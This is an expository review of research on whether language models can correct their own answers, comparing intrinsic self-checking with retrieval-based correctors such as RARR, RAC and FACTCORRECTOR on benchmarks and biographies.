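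BBEH contains 23 kinds of difficult reasoning problem. HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, contains expert-level questions, and Stav and colleagues used 200 of its multiple-choice questions. The Gemini Pro row combines two versions of the model because Google withdrew the first during the experiment.

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and made almost none of their right answers wrong. On HLE, they made a large share of their right answers wrong, yet every model's score rose, two of them significantly, because the models had few right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku initially answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly, and only five of those were still right after revision. It also corrected 22 wrong answers, so its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%.

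If the first and revised answers were unrelated and each had a 12% chance of being right, revision would correct 12% of wrong answers and spoil 88% of right ones. Claude's revisions on HLE were not far from those rates. Comparing the revised answers with fresh samples would show whether the review contributed anything, but Stav and colleagues did not do this. They list sampling and majority voting among the methods they left for later.

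The SAT gains are too large to dismiss in this way, though the prompts may account for some of them. The first prompt asked for values that satisfy every condition. The second told the model to act as a sceptical verifier and go through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt added no facts about the problem, but it did add a checking procedure. By Kamoi and colleagues' rule, the first prompt should also have told the model to check each condition before answering.

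Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each type of BBEH problem was to verify. Types rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from self-correction, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while sports questions lost 2.5 and film recommendations lost 4.3. The relation is loose, since the house puzzles were rated fairly low for ease of verification, but it is consistent with the SAT result.

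A separate test used the word game Codenames, in which the model gives a one-word clue and there is no single correct answer. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models revised less often and improved slightly. The study did not test long-form writing, where this kind of over-editing would also be a concern.

### Methods with and without outside sources

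Tie and colleagues made a broader comparison with their benchmark, CorrectBench, testing intrinsic methods and methods that use outside tools or sources on the same question sets, with models mostly from 2024. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points. RCI is the method whose prompts Huang and colleagues reused for maths and common sense. Reflexion has a model write notes on a failed attempt before trying again, and Tie and colleagues ran it with and without tools. MATH is a set of competition problems.

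| | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI, intrinsic | −1.1 | −3.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Self-Refine, intrinsic | +4.7 | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 |
| Reflexion with tools | +7.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 |
| RARR, with search | +4.7 | +0.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 |

The Reflexion rows are the most informative because the method stays roughly the same while its access to outside information changes. Reflexion lowered accuracy by 10 points or more on all four tests without tools and raised it on all four with tools. Tie and colleagues describe external correction as generally steadier. Exceptions include CRITIC, a tool-based method that lowered GSM8K accuracy by 9.0 points.

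Self-Refine's gains show that an intrinsic method can also raise scores, but they don't establish whether models recognise their errors. Tie and colleagues compared the methods with a plain prompt and with a request for step-by-step reasoning, but their main comparison didn't include a majority vote with the same number of model calls. It is also unclear how a web search helps with a competition maths problem, so part of RARR's gain on MATH may come from working the problem a second time. Each set contributed about 100 questions, so a single model's score has a standard error of about four points at 80% accuracy.

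In the test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reviser, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of wrong answers across three of the harder sets and made 7.5% of right answers wrong. RARR, which uses search, corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. If those rates stayed constant, Chain-of-Verification would stop improving accuracy once about 84% of the first answers were right, and RARR once about 91% were. Search improved both rates here, but most of the difference between the two thresholds comes from RARR making fewer right answers wrong.

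### Are the remaining errors harder to fix?

One proposed reason for weak self-correction, which Li calls the error depth hypothesis, is that stronger models make errors that are harder to correct. A weaker model often makes arithmetic errors that it can correct on a second pass. A stronger model gets the arithmetic right but fails when it misinterprets the problem, and it may well misinterpret the problem again on rereading.

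Li's evidence is the lower correction rate of DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models in the maths experiment. But the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The error classification is weaker evidence still. Li had each model label its own mistakes, and reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek percentages (44, 33 and 22) can't describe all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%. They would match four, three and two errors out of nine.

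Li also let the models try up to three times. GPT-3.5 then corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, while DeepSeek corrected only 20%. However, the experiment began with solutions already known to be wrong, so there were no correct answers that the extra rounds could make worse. This puts it close to the oracle-label setting.

Stav and colleagues' results for newer models only partly support the hypothesis. Gemini Pro, by far the most accurate of the five models on BBEH, corrected 9% of its errors on the open questions, the lowest share of any model. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected 25%, a higher share than three of the other four models.

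Some version of the idea is probably true, for a reason that also affects sampling consistency. As a model improves, errors it repeats across samples should make up a larger share of its remaining errors, and trying again does little to fix them.

### Errors under the model's own name

A different explanation is that models can detect an error but treat their own words as settled. Chat models receive input as messages labelled by source, such as the user, a tool like a calculator, or the model itself. The model's earlier reasoning is labelled as its own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the test with an added copy of the claim, labelled as coming from the user, a tool or a stored memory.

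Chen and colleagues found that models usually flagged more errors when a copy of the error was labelled as coming from outside their own reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of 30 planted maths errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and 26 when the same words also appeared as a stored memory. Qwen2.5 72B went from five to 21. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each, and found a significant increase under at least one outside label in ten of them. Repetition doesn't explain the effect, because Qwen flagged only seven errors when they put the second copy inside its own reasoning. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain mistakes did not help either.

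However, the models' final answers did not improve significantly. Llama gave the right final answer to 70% of the problems even when it flagged no errors, because it often recalculated a wrong step without mentioning the error. The outside label made models more willing to name an error, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from solving more problems. Naming the error is still useful when checking a draft, since a reviser needs to know which sentence to change.

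Relabelling may not have the same effect on factual errors. The model can recognise a planted error because it can calculate that 5 × 16 is 80. A false birth year in a biography usually comes from the model's own memory, and copying it into another message doesn't provide the correct year. Relabelling should help most with mistakes that the model would catch in someone else's text. Chain-of-Verification's biography prompts may already get some of this benefit, because they present the model's own answers as text "From another source".

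The effect also shrinks or disappears in models that already find the errors. In a small check of 57 trials, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, flagged every planted error under every label.

### Models that check themselves before answering

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before answering, often with phrases like "let me check that". Their developers train them on problems with known answers, so they may have learned to correct themselves in a way that earlier models had not. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these models correct themselves. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five maths tests and found every point where the model reached a possible final answer. They counted any reasoning between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

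More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the words and symbols each model generated, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures are less bad than they look because most of the reflections follow an answer that is already right, where the best outcome is no change. For a model that starts at 80%, a rise of two points cuts its errors by a tenth. All eight models improved after reflection, unlike GPT-4 in 2023.

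Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after a complete first answer, so they miss any errors the model caught while producing it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examines the smaller checks within a chain of reasoning and finds that roughly 85–95% of them only confirm an earlier step. If one check in ten corrects something, a solution with 20 checks contains two corrections on average. According to the study, such corrections seldom changed the final answer.

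*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) suggests that checks made after the first answer help little. DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers this way, all by changing their format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Self-checking may be most valuable in training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on worked solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth possible answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. The longer solutions raised accuracy by about four points more than the shorter ones. Nearly all of that difference came from better first answers, with only 0.3 points from later corrections.

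There is also a theoretical case for self-checking with a weak checker. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) derives conditions under which checking each step improves the final answer. In the simplest setting, the checker only has to do better than random guessing. This seems to conflict with the finding that a decent checker can still do harm, but the two results assume different responses to a false alarm. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p, and the checker has catch rate r and false-alarm rate f. If the model discards every rejected step and tries again until one passes, the chance that the accepted step is right is

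p(1 − f) ÷ [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

which is greater than p whenever r is greater than f. With p = 0.75, r = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the chance rises to 87%. A false alarm here costs only another attempt, and the new step has to pass the same check. When a model simply rewrites a flagged answer, a false alarm can replace a right answer with a wrong one that nothing checks again. The formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of being right. If the model never learned a fact, p is close to zero, and no number of attempts will help much.

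### Which claim survives

Models in 2026 can correct their own work when the task gives them a reliable test to apply, so the claim that "large language models cannot self-correct" is too broad. On SAT problems, they do this while rarely making correct answers wrong. Reasoning models also improve slightly on maths when they reconsider their answers.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that asking a model to recheck its answer doesn't reliably improve it when the recheck brings neither new information nor an easier way to verify the answer. Scores do sometimes rise under these conditions, as on HLE, but a fresh attempt might have done as well. The recent studies that report gains did not compare rechecking with a fresh attempt using equal compute.

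Most names, dates and places in a biography fall under the narrower claim, because checking them from memory means recalling the same fact again. This is an inference from tests on short answers, maths and puzzles, and results could differ for a long factual draft from a strong reasoning model. It suggests that checking from memory can help with contradictions within the text, claims the model can check in another way, and details it would drop if asked how sure it was.

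## How RARR searches for evidence and edits the draft

A model that rechecks a birth year from memory has to recall the same fact twice, but a search can supply a fact the model never learned. RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, searches after the draft is written. Gao and colleagues published it in 2022 and designed it to work on text from any model, with only a few worked examples in its prompts. Its results therefore come from drafting and editing models that are now several generations old. Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

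### From draft to revised text

The main version uses PaLM 540B, a large Google language model, to write the questions, compare the draft with the evidence and make the edits. Each of the three prompts contains six to eight worked examples. One example, which the research team wrote by hand rather than generating with the system, appears in all three. Its draft claims that the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, that it does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, and that this "nasal cycle" prevents a buildup of mucus.

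1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the draft that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch. RARR samples this list three times and merges the results, because a single list may miss a claim.
2. RARR sends each question to Google and retrieves five web pages. It moves a four-sentence window along each page, and a smaller model scores how relevant each window is to the question. RARR keeps only the best snippet for each question.
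3. PaLM receives the draft, one question and its snippet. It writes out the answer that each text implies, then judges whether they agree. Here the draft implies 45 minutes and the snippet implies two hours, so they disagree.
4. If there is a disagreement, another prompt tells PaLM to identify the wrong part and rewrite the draft with as little change as possible. "About every 45 minutes" becomes "about every 2 hours". RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.
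5. RARR repeats the comparison for the next question, using the draft as edited so far.
6. When it has worked through all the questions, RARR picks up to five snippets to accompany the revised text as a report.

For the last step, RARR tries every possible set of up to five snippets and keeps the one that best covers the questions. If s(q, e) is the relevance of snippet e to question q, the coverage of a report A is

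coverage = Σᵢ max s(qᵢ, e)

where the maximum is over the snippets in A. A snippet that answers several questions can therefore take the place of several narrower ones.

For a draft that leads to eight questions and two disagreements, RARR makes three PaLM calls for the questions, eight for the comparisons and two for the edits, and runs eight searches. The comparisons can't run in parallel because each one uses the text as edited so far. Gao and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, and later correctors are faster.

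The order of the snippets could also affect the result. If two questions cover the same fact and their snippets conflict, an edit based on the second snippet can undo one based on the first.

The edit in the nasal-cycle example contains an error. The retrieved snippet cites a small 2016 study in PLOS One, almost certainly *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle* (Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues, 2016). That study recorded the airflow of 33 people over 24 hours and found that the cycle lasted about 2.0 hours when they were awake and 4.5 hours when they were asleep. The snippet gives only the two-hour figure, and the edit puts it in a sentence about sleep. Two hours is closer to 4.5 hours than 45 minutes is, but it is still less than half, and the sentence now appears to have a source.

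### Scoring support and preservation

Gao and colleagues score a revision on attribution and preservation. Their attribution score adapts a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement passes the test if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to [source], [statement]." For RARR, human raters gave each sentence 1 if at least one snippet in the report fully supported it and 0 otherwise. The attribution score is the average across sentences.

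This test is strict for long sentences. If a sentence says a series was first broadcast on September 24, 1973, and the snippet gives only the year, the whole sentence scores 0. The test is lenient about conflicting evidence, because a sentence still scores 1 if one snippet supports it and another contradicts it.

Preservation combines a human judgment with a count of changed characters:

preservation = I × max(1 − d ÷ L, 0)

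I is 1 if a rater finds that the revision fully keeps the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. L is the length of the draft in characters, and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the revision. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a 170-character draft takes seven of these operations, so that revision would score about 96%.

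Raters are instructed to ignore factual details when they judge intent. In one example, two passages about Britain's National Health Service count as very similar even though the budget is £176.5 billion in one and £118 billion in the other. This makes sense for a system meant to correct wrong details. But it also means that an edit that replaces a right figure with a wrong one is penalized only for the few characters it changes, so a high preservation score doesn't show that the true claims survived.

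The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution A and preservation P:

combined = 2AP ÷ (A + P)

An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the draft with the text of a web page, but its preservation would be close to zero, and so would its combined score.

### Results on drafts from PaLM and LaMDA

The tests used three kinds of draft, with 150 passages of each. PaLM wrote short factual passages to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It also wrote chains of reasoning for StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts. LaMDA, a Google model for conversation, wrote replies for QReCC, a set of dialogues in which each question depends on the ones before it.

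Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems. EFEC, from Thorne and Vlachos's *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2020), rewrites a false claim so that evidence supports it. In LaMDA's revision procedure, the model writes a reply, searches, and then rewrites the reply. In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan and colleagues found that larger models still fell far behind people on groundedness, the extent to which a reply contains claims that someone can check against a known source, but that search tools could improve it significantly.

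All the figures below are percentages, apart from the combined score, and all come from human raters except the character counts.

| Drafts | Editor | Attribution, before → after | Intent kept | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
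| PaLM, StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| LaMDA, QReCC | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |

RARR kept the intent of at least 90% of the drafts in every set. EFEC achieved higher attribution, mainly by discarding text. One draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, dated the commission's creation to 2014 and wrongly dated its report to 2016. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and nothing else. EFEC reduced the passage to one sentence about the commission's creation in 2014, which is fully attributed but omits the judge and the report. Cutting a draft raises attribution, as it does FActScore, because both are percentages of the text that remains.

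EFEC's behaviour probably comes from its training. The version in this comparison was trained on pairs of single sentences, not paragraphs. Each pair contained a fact from Wikipedia and a claim that annotators had made by altering it. Thorne and Vlachos thought a correction needed more than support from evidence. In one of their examples, rewriting the claim that France is in South America as "France is a republic" would produce a supported sentence, but the proper correction is that France is in Europe.

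LaMDA was also used outside its usual setting. Its conversations start with a user message, so for the PaLM passages the researchers inserted a made-up one, "Tell me something interesting." LaMDA often rewrote the passage in a chatty style and changed what it was about. Its attribution scores start from different values because it ran its own searches. Gao and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that the older systems weren't designed for this task, and don't claim that RARR is the best possible method.

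### Why most sentences remained unsupported

After RARR's revisions, the reports still failed to support 56.6% of sentences on Natural Questions, 68.5% on StrategyQA and 71.7% on QReCC. About four-fifths of the final attribution on Natural Questions was there before RARR edited the text, so finding evidence for PaLM's original sentences contributed much more to the score than editing did. The net gain from editing was about 12% of the initially unsupported sentences on Natural Questions, 9% on StrategyQA and 17% on QReCC.

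Many of the unsupported sentences may well be true. Some are too obvious for anyone to have written down. A search for evidence that video games require electricity, for example, tends to find pages on related topics instead. Other sentences contain several facts, and no single four-sentence snippet covers them all.

To see how much better an editor could do, the researchers edited 30 of the Natural Questions drafts by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. Their edits reached 100% attribution with a preservation score of 88%, so the drafts could be fully supported without heavy rewriting. RARR changed at least as much text, with a preservation score of 83% on this set, but reached only 43% attribution. The comparison slightly favors the hand edits because the researchers judged their own work, while outside raters scored RARR.

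Search seems to have been a larger obstacle than the questions. In a manual check of 40 drafts, the questions fully covered the text in more than 80% of cases. Search worked best for distinct entities, such as a film or a person, and less well for general or abstract claims. Gao and colleagues suspect that better search would close much of the gap, though Bing and Google gave nearly identical results.

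The size of the editing model mattered more than the size of the model that wrote the questions. The researchers measured this with an automatic version of the attribution score, in which a smaller model estimates whether a snippet supports a sentence. The automatic score is about 10 points higher than the human score on Natural Questions, but the two correlate well (0.74). With PaLM 540B at every step, RARR raised the automatic score from 45.6 to 54.9. Using a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM to write the questions gave almost the same result (54.6), but using it for the editing too gave only 49.9. Repeated runs of the full system varied by about one point, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

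RARR did little to improve attribution on some kinds of text. On summaries of news articles, the automatic attribution score fell slightly, from 18.3 to 16.9. Many of these summaries described people who weren't widely known, and a search for where John Doe lived could return evidence about a different John Doe. On long explanations that PaLM wrote for ELI5, a dataset collected from online forums, the score rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. These explanations contained many opinions, and some rested on a false premise that only a complete rewrite could fix, which RARR's limit on the size of edits rules out.

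### How the edits go wrong

RARR worked best on names and numbers. For example, after finding a page about a song, it correctly changed the songwriter's name from Henry Roth to Jules Shear. It also made no edits to 90% of the Natural Questions drafts in which raters had already found nearly every sentence attributable.

Irrelevant evidence could make RARR replace a true claim with a false one. One draft correctly named NBC as the network that had shown the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* in the 1980s. RARR found a snippet from a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. It kept the original dates, which produced the claim that the series ran on MeTV from 1988 to 1992. The snippet doesn't support those dates. A checker that works from memory can also wrongly flag a true claim, but here the search results caused the error.

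A correct edit can also leave a text inconsistent. One StrategyQA question asks whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers. The draft claimed that he has five fingers and concluded that one hand is enough. RARR found an article about cartoon characters with four fingers and corrected the number, but left the conclusion unchanged. The edit improved the text's attribution, although the answer is still wrong and no longer follows from the number of fingers.

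The agreement check prevents some unnecessary edits. In a test without it, RARR revised the draft after every search, whether or not the snippet conflicted with it. One draft attributed the arrival of crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The snippet described ballast water from ships as a major way non-native marine species spread, but didn't mention this starfish. RARR still changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water". Both versions conflict with the draft's first sentence, which describes the starfish as native to the reef. A check for contradictions within the text might have caught that without a search.

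Removing the agreement check lowered the share of characters that survived revision from 89.6% to 82.6% on Natural Questions, and lowered the automatic attribution score from 54.9 to 50.6. On StrategyQA, the share of surviving characters fell by a similar amount, but the attribution score rose slightly, from 45.1 to 46.9. The extra edits evidently brought some sentences closer to the snippets, though the score doesn't measure whether those sentences became more accurate.

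The worked examples in the prompts may have encouraged some of these errors. The agreement prompt has four examples of agreement, four of disagreement, and none in which PaLM concludes that the article doesn't answer the question. In one example, the question is who produced a song. The article mentions only a producer's remix of it, but in the sample answer this counts as confirmation. PaLM could easily learn from this to read too much into a page about watching a series on MeTV.

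The editing prompt has a similar problem. In one example, the draft dates a company to 1854 and gives it a history of over 160 years. The model answer corrects the date to 1905 but keeps the 160 years, although only 117 years had passed by 2022. This is the same mistake as the one about Homer's fingers. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether better examples would reduce these errors, though the experiment would have taken little effort.

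RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no support. It edits only when a snippet disagrees with the draft, and often no source contradicts an invented detail. If a biography credits a footballer with a prize that never existed, no web page is likely to deny that he won it. The size limit also makes deletion harder, since removing even the short sentence about sleep from the nasal-cycle draft, with the space after it, would take 51 deletions. Chain-of-Verification has nearly the opposite tendency, and improved biographies mostly by dropping claims. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR keeps some invented claims it should remove, but point out that other unsupported claims need no source and that it is difficult to tell the two kinds apart.

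### Effect on final answers

Attribution doesn't show that a revised passage is true, but two of the test sets use questions with known answers, so accuracy can be checked. For Natural Questions, the researchers gave PaLM each question with the revised passage and had it extract a short answer. Accuracy was roughly 5% higher than with the original passages. This is the paper's best evidence that RARR made drafts more accurate, though it covers only the fact that answers each question. It also doesn't show how many correct answers the edits made wrong, because the figure is a net change.

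For StrategyQA, PaLM generated a yes-or-no answer from the revised reasoning. Accuracy fell with every editor, by up to 2.6%. If the test used the 150 passages in the set, the largest drop is about four answers and may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest two causes: misleading search results and edits that correct one step without updating later ones. The second seems especially likely to matter here, because a reasoning chain is useful only if its conclusion follows from its facts.

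### Searching with a question or with the draft's own words

RARR could skip the questions and search with each sentence of the draft. Gao and colleagues tested this and warn that it can encourage confirmation bias, because a search for a sentence tends to find pages that repeat it. The table below shows the automatic attribution scores before and after editing, with the percentage of characters preserved in brackets.

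| Search with | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 45.6 → 54.9 (89.6) | 37.6 → 45.1 (89.9) | 18.8 → 29.4 (80.2) |
| Sentences from the draft | 49.1 → 52.1 (97.0) | 43.7 → 44.3 (98.8) | 19.0 → 19.6 (97.0) |

On the two sets of PaLM drafts, searching with sentences found more support for the draft as written, and RARR then changed very little. This could reflect confirmation bias, or sentences could simply be better at finding evidence for true claims. Sentence searches also depended more on pages written in the same style as the draft. Excluding Wikipedia from the results lowered the combined score on Natural Questions by 7.5 points for sentence searches and 3.8 for question searches.

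What matters is how often a search finds support for false claims as well as for true ones. Suppose it finds a supporting page for a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones. Once it has found such a page,

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × a ÷ b

If a draft has 30 true claims and 10 false ones, the odds that a given claim is true start at 3 to 1. Suppose a neutral question finds a supporting page for 80% of the true claims (a = 0.8) and 10% of the false ones (b = 0.1). Finding such a page then raises the odds to 24 to 1. If searching with the sentence itself gives a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, a supporting page raises them only to 5.7 to 1. The sentence search finds more support overall, but that support is weaker evidence that a claim is true. It also limits how many errors the system can catch, because half of the false claims come with a page that agrees with them. These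 rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for RARR.

Gao and colleagues illustrate confirmation bias with a draft that named California as the top peach-producing state. A neutral question led to a newer article that put South Carolina first, and RARR edited the draft to match. They treat this as a case where the neutral question led to more current information.

The draft, however, was right. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *California continues to lead U.S. peach harvest*, California harvested 475,000 tons in 2022, the year the RARR paper appeared, and South Carolina harvested 67,400. California has long led in both fresh and canning peaches, so the newer article would have been wrong about either kind alone. California still led in 2024, with 525,990 tons to South Carolina's 84,630, according to Clemson University's *Peaches*. The neutral question therefore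 led RARR to replace a true claim with a false one that had a source. A neutral question makes the search less dependent on the draft, but the page it finds can still be wrong. RARR is especially vulnerable to this error because it keeps only one snippet per question and so can't compare it with a second source.

Results differ in later experiments on how much the wording of a search affects the outcome. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that has a model write an imaginary article about a claim, then looks for real documents that resemble it. They had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported, refuted or took a balanced view of 500 claims. For any two of these approaches, only 42% to 56% of the documents found by either were found by both. But the final verdicts changed little. Supporting articles shifted 4% of all verdicts from "refuted"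 to "supported", and the other two approaches changed no category by more than 0.8 points.

Claims that changed in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals. Llama also refused to write some of the supporting articles, which affected 94 of the 500 claims and made the test of that approach weaker than intended. All the searches used the same fixed collection of evidence, which may limit how much a biased query can mislead a system.

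Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found much larger effects in some current models. They gave models a search tool and questions about fictional people and events. When the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it, accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models also became much less likely to find a document with the right answer. Luna more often repeated the wrong name in its searches, and because the tool matched keywords, those searches favoured documents containing that name. Searching with a sentence from a draft carries the same risk.

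Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so the problem isn't common to all current models. Some of the effect may come from deference to the user, which wouldn't arise in the same way when a system checks a draft. The documents were very short and artificial, and a real search engine does more than match keywords.

Better searching didn't always solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found documents with the right answer as often as before, but the wrong guess still lowered their accuracy by 15 and 21 points, respectively. Xiao and Yu then told the models to look for evidence against their current hypothesis. This raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, though the model opened documents with the right answer hardly more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often and became 10.5 points less accurate.

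## What later retrieval-based correctors fix and what errors they introduce

RARR runs a separate search for each question about a draft and edits the text repeatedly, using one snippet each time. Newer correctors either search less or use more evidence at once. Retrieval Augmented Correction (RAC; Li and Flanigan, 2025) makes a single query per draft, based on the user's request rather than the draft's wording. For a biography, it searches Google for the person's name plus "Wikipedia", discards results that don't mention the person and keeps the first Wikipedia article.

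### One search per draft

A language model splits the draft into claims. If the draft came from memory, the model goes through every claim with the article in its prompt, correcting those that are wrong and repeating the rest unchanged. If the article was in the prompt when the model wrote the draft, most claims are probably true, so the model first labels each one true, false or not mentioned, and corrects only the false ones. A final prompt contains the draft, the resulting list of claims under the heading "Verified facts", and an instruction to write a corrected answer.

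In the version with labels, that list includes the claims the article doesn't mention. An invented prize can therefore reach the last step as a "verified fact". Li and Flanigan also tried removing such claims but got worse results in preliminary experiments.

On biographies written from memory, RAC raised GPT-3.5's FActScore from 78.9 to 88.2. RARR, which Li and Flanigan ran with the same model and retrieved text, reached only 79.6. EVER, which runs three kinds of search for each sentence, scored 93.3 but took about 25 times as long as RAC.

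| Method | Time, relative to an uncorrected draft | Tokens, relative to an uncorrected draft |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 3.9 | 3 |
| CRITIC | 8.1 | 21 |
| RARR | 70 | 21 |
| EVER | 98 | 13 |

RAC corrects biographies using Wikipedia, the same source that FActScore checks them against, so RAC's gain could be smaller for subjects without a Wikipedia page. On 100 LongFact questions, which ask for detailed answers about particular objects and concepts, RAC raised GPT-4o's score only from 71.9 to 73.6, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

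RAC can also introduce errors by replacing a claim with a comment on that claim. Llama 2's draft about the actress Sara Paxton credited her with the series *Houdini & Doyle* and with work for animal welfare. The corrected biography states that she has not appeared in the series and that the welfare work is "not mentioned in the passage". A reader who never saw the draft would wonder why the biography mentions either. The Wikipedia article is also unlikely to list series she wasn't in, so the corrector probably denied the role only because the article didn't mention it.

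### Would searching first have been better?

Kamoi and colleagues object to comparisons like these because a system that can search after writing could also have searched before writing. An improvement over a draft written from memory may only reflect how needlessly weak that draft was. Li and Flanigan also had each model write its biographies with the retrieved article in the prompt, so their results allow a direct test of this objection. The table gives FActScores.

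| | From memory | From memory, then corrected | Search first | Search first, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |

For four of the five models, searching first with no correction step beat searching afterwards by 5 to 10 points. For GPT-4o, searching afterwards did better by two points, which is more than the margins of error.

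Correcting a draft that already used search added 0.2 to 1.3 points. This range overstates the gain, because the table reports the best of several configurations for each model. For the three small models, the best configuration used GPT-3.5 to correct these drafts. When the small models corrected the drafts themselves, they gained half a point or nothing.

Li and Flanigan also tested GPT-3.5 with perfect retrieval, giving it the reference article from the biography dataset. It scored 97.6 when the article was in the prompt from the start, and 88.4 when it wrote a draft from memory and then used the article to correct it. This is probably because a draft written from the article mostly contains claims the article supports, while the corrector of a draft written from memory also has to handle claims the article never mentions.

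The LongFact results are consistent with this. GPT-4o scored 82.9 when it searched first, 73.6 when it corrected a draft from memory, and 83.0 when it did both.

The small models show the opposite result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Llama 2 scored 60.7 from memory, 63.4 with search first, and 77.8 when RAC corrected the draft from memory. But the scoring software measures whether an answer resembles known right answers more than known wrong ones, and RAC's correction prompt specifies a single concise sentence, so part of the gain may come from giving answers in the expected form. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also have identical starting scores on all three measures in the results table, which looks like a copying error. I therefore put more weight on the biography results.

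Correctors can also make good drafts worse. RARR lowered the score of GPT-3.5's search-first biographies from 93.4 to 85.5. With RAC, the score for Llama 2's search-first drafts fell from 90.2 to 81.4 when the model corrected every claim instead of only those it had labelled false. On drafts Llama 2 wrote from memory, however, correcting only the claims labelled false gave a score of 50.4, compared with 79.8 for correcting every claim, presumably because the model failed to label most of its false claims as false. The labels lower both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate, so whether they help depends on how many claims were false to begin with.

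The objection mostly holds for a system that writes its own text and can search at any time. It does not apply when the draft already exists, such as when an editor receives a report from a colleague or a forum answer from a stranger.

### Weighing several pages at once

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) works largely with drafts of that kind. The system, from IBM Research, collects several pages for each claim and assesses them together before changing anything.

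1. A language model splits the draft into claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, and the system takes the top three results with up to 4,000 characters of text from each page.
3. A model compares claims with pages, and pages with one another. It labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neutral, with a probability, and the system ignores the neutral pairs.
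4. The rest form a graph. Every claim and every page is a point that can be true or false, and every supporting or contradicting pair is a link.
5. The system calculates the probability that each claim is true, given all the links.
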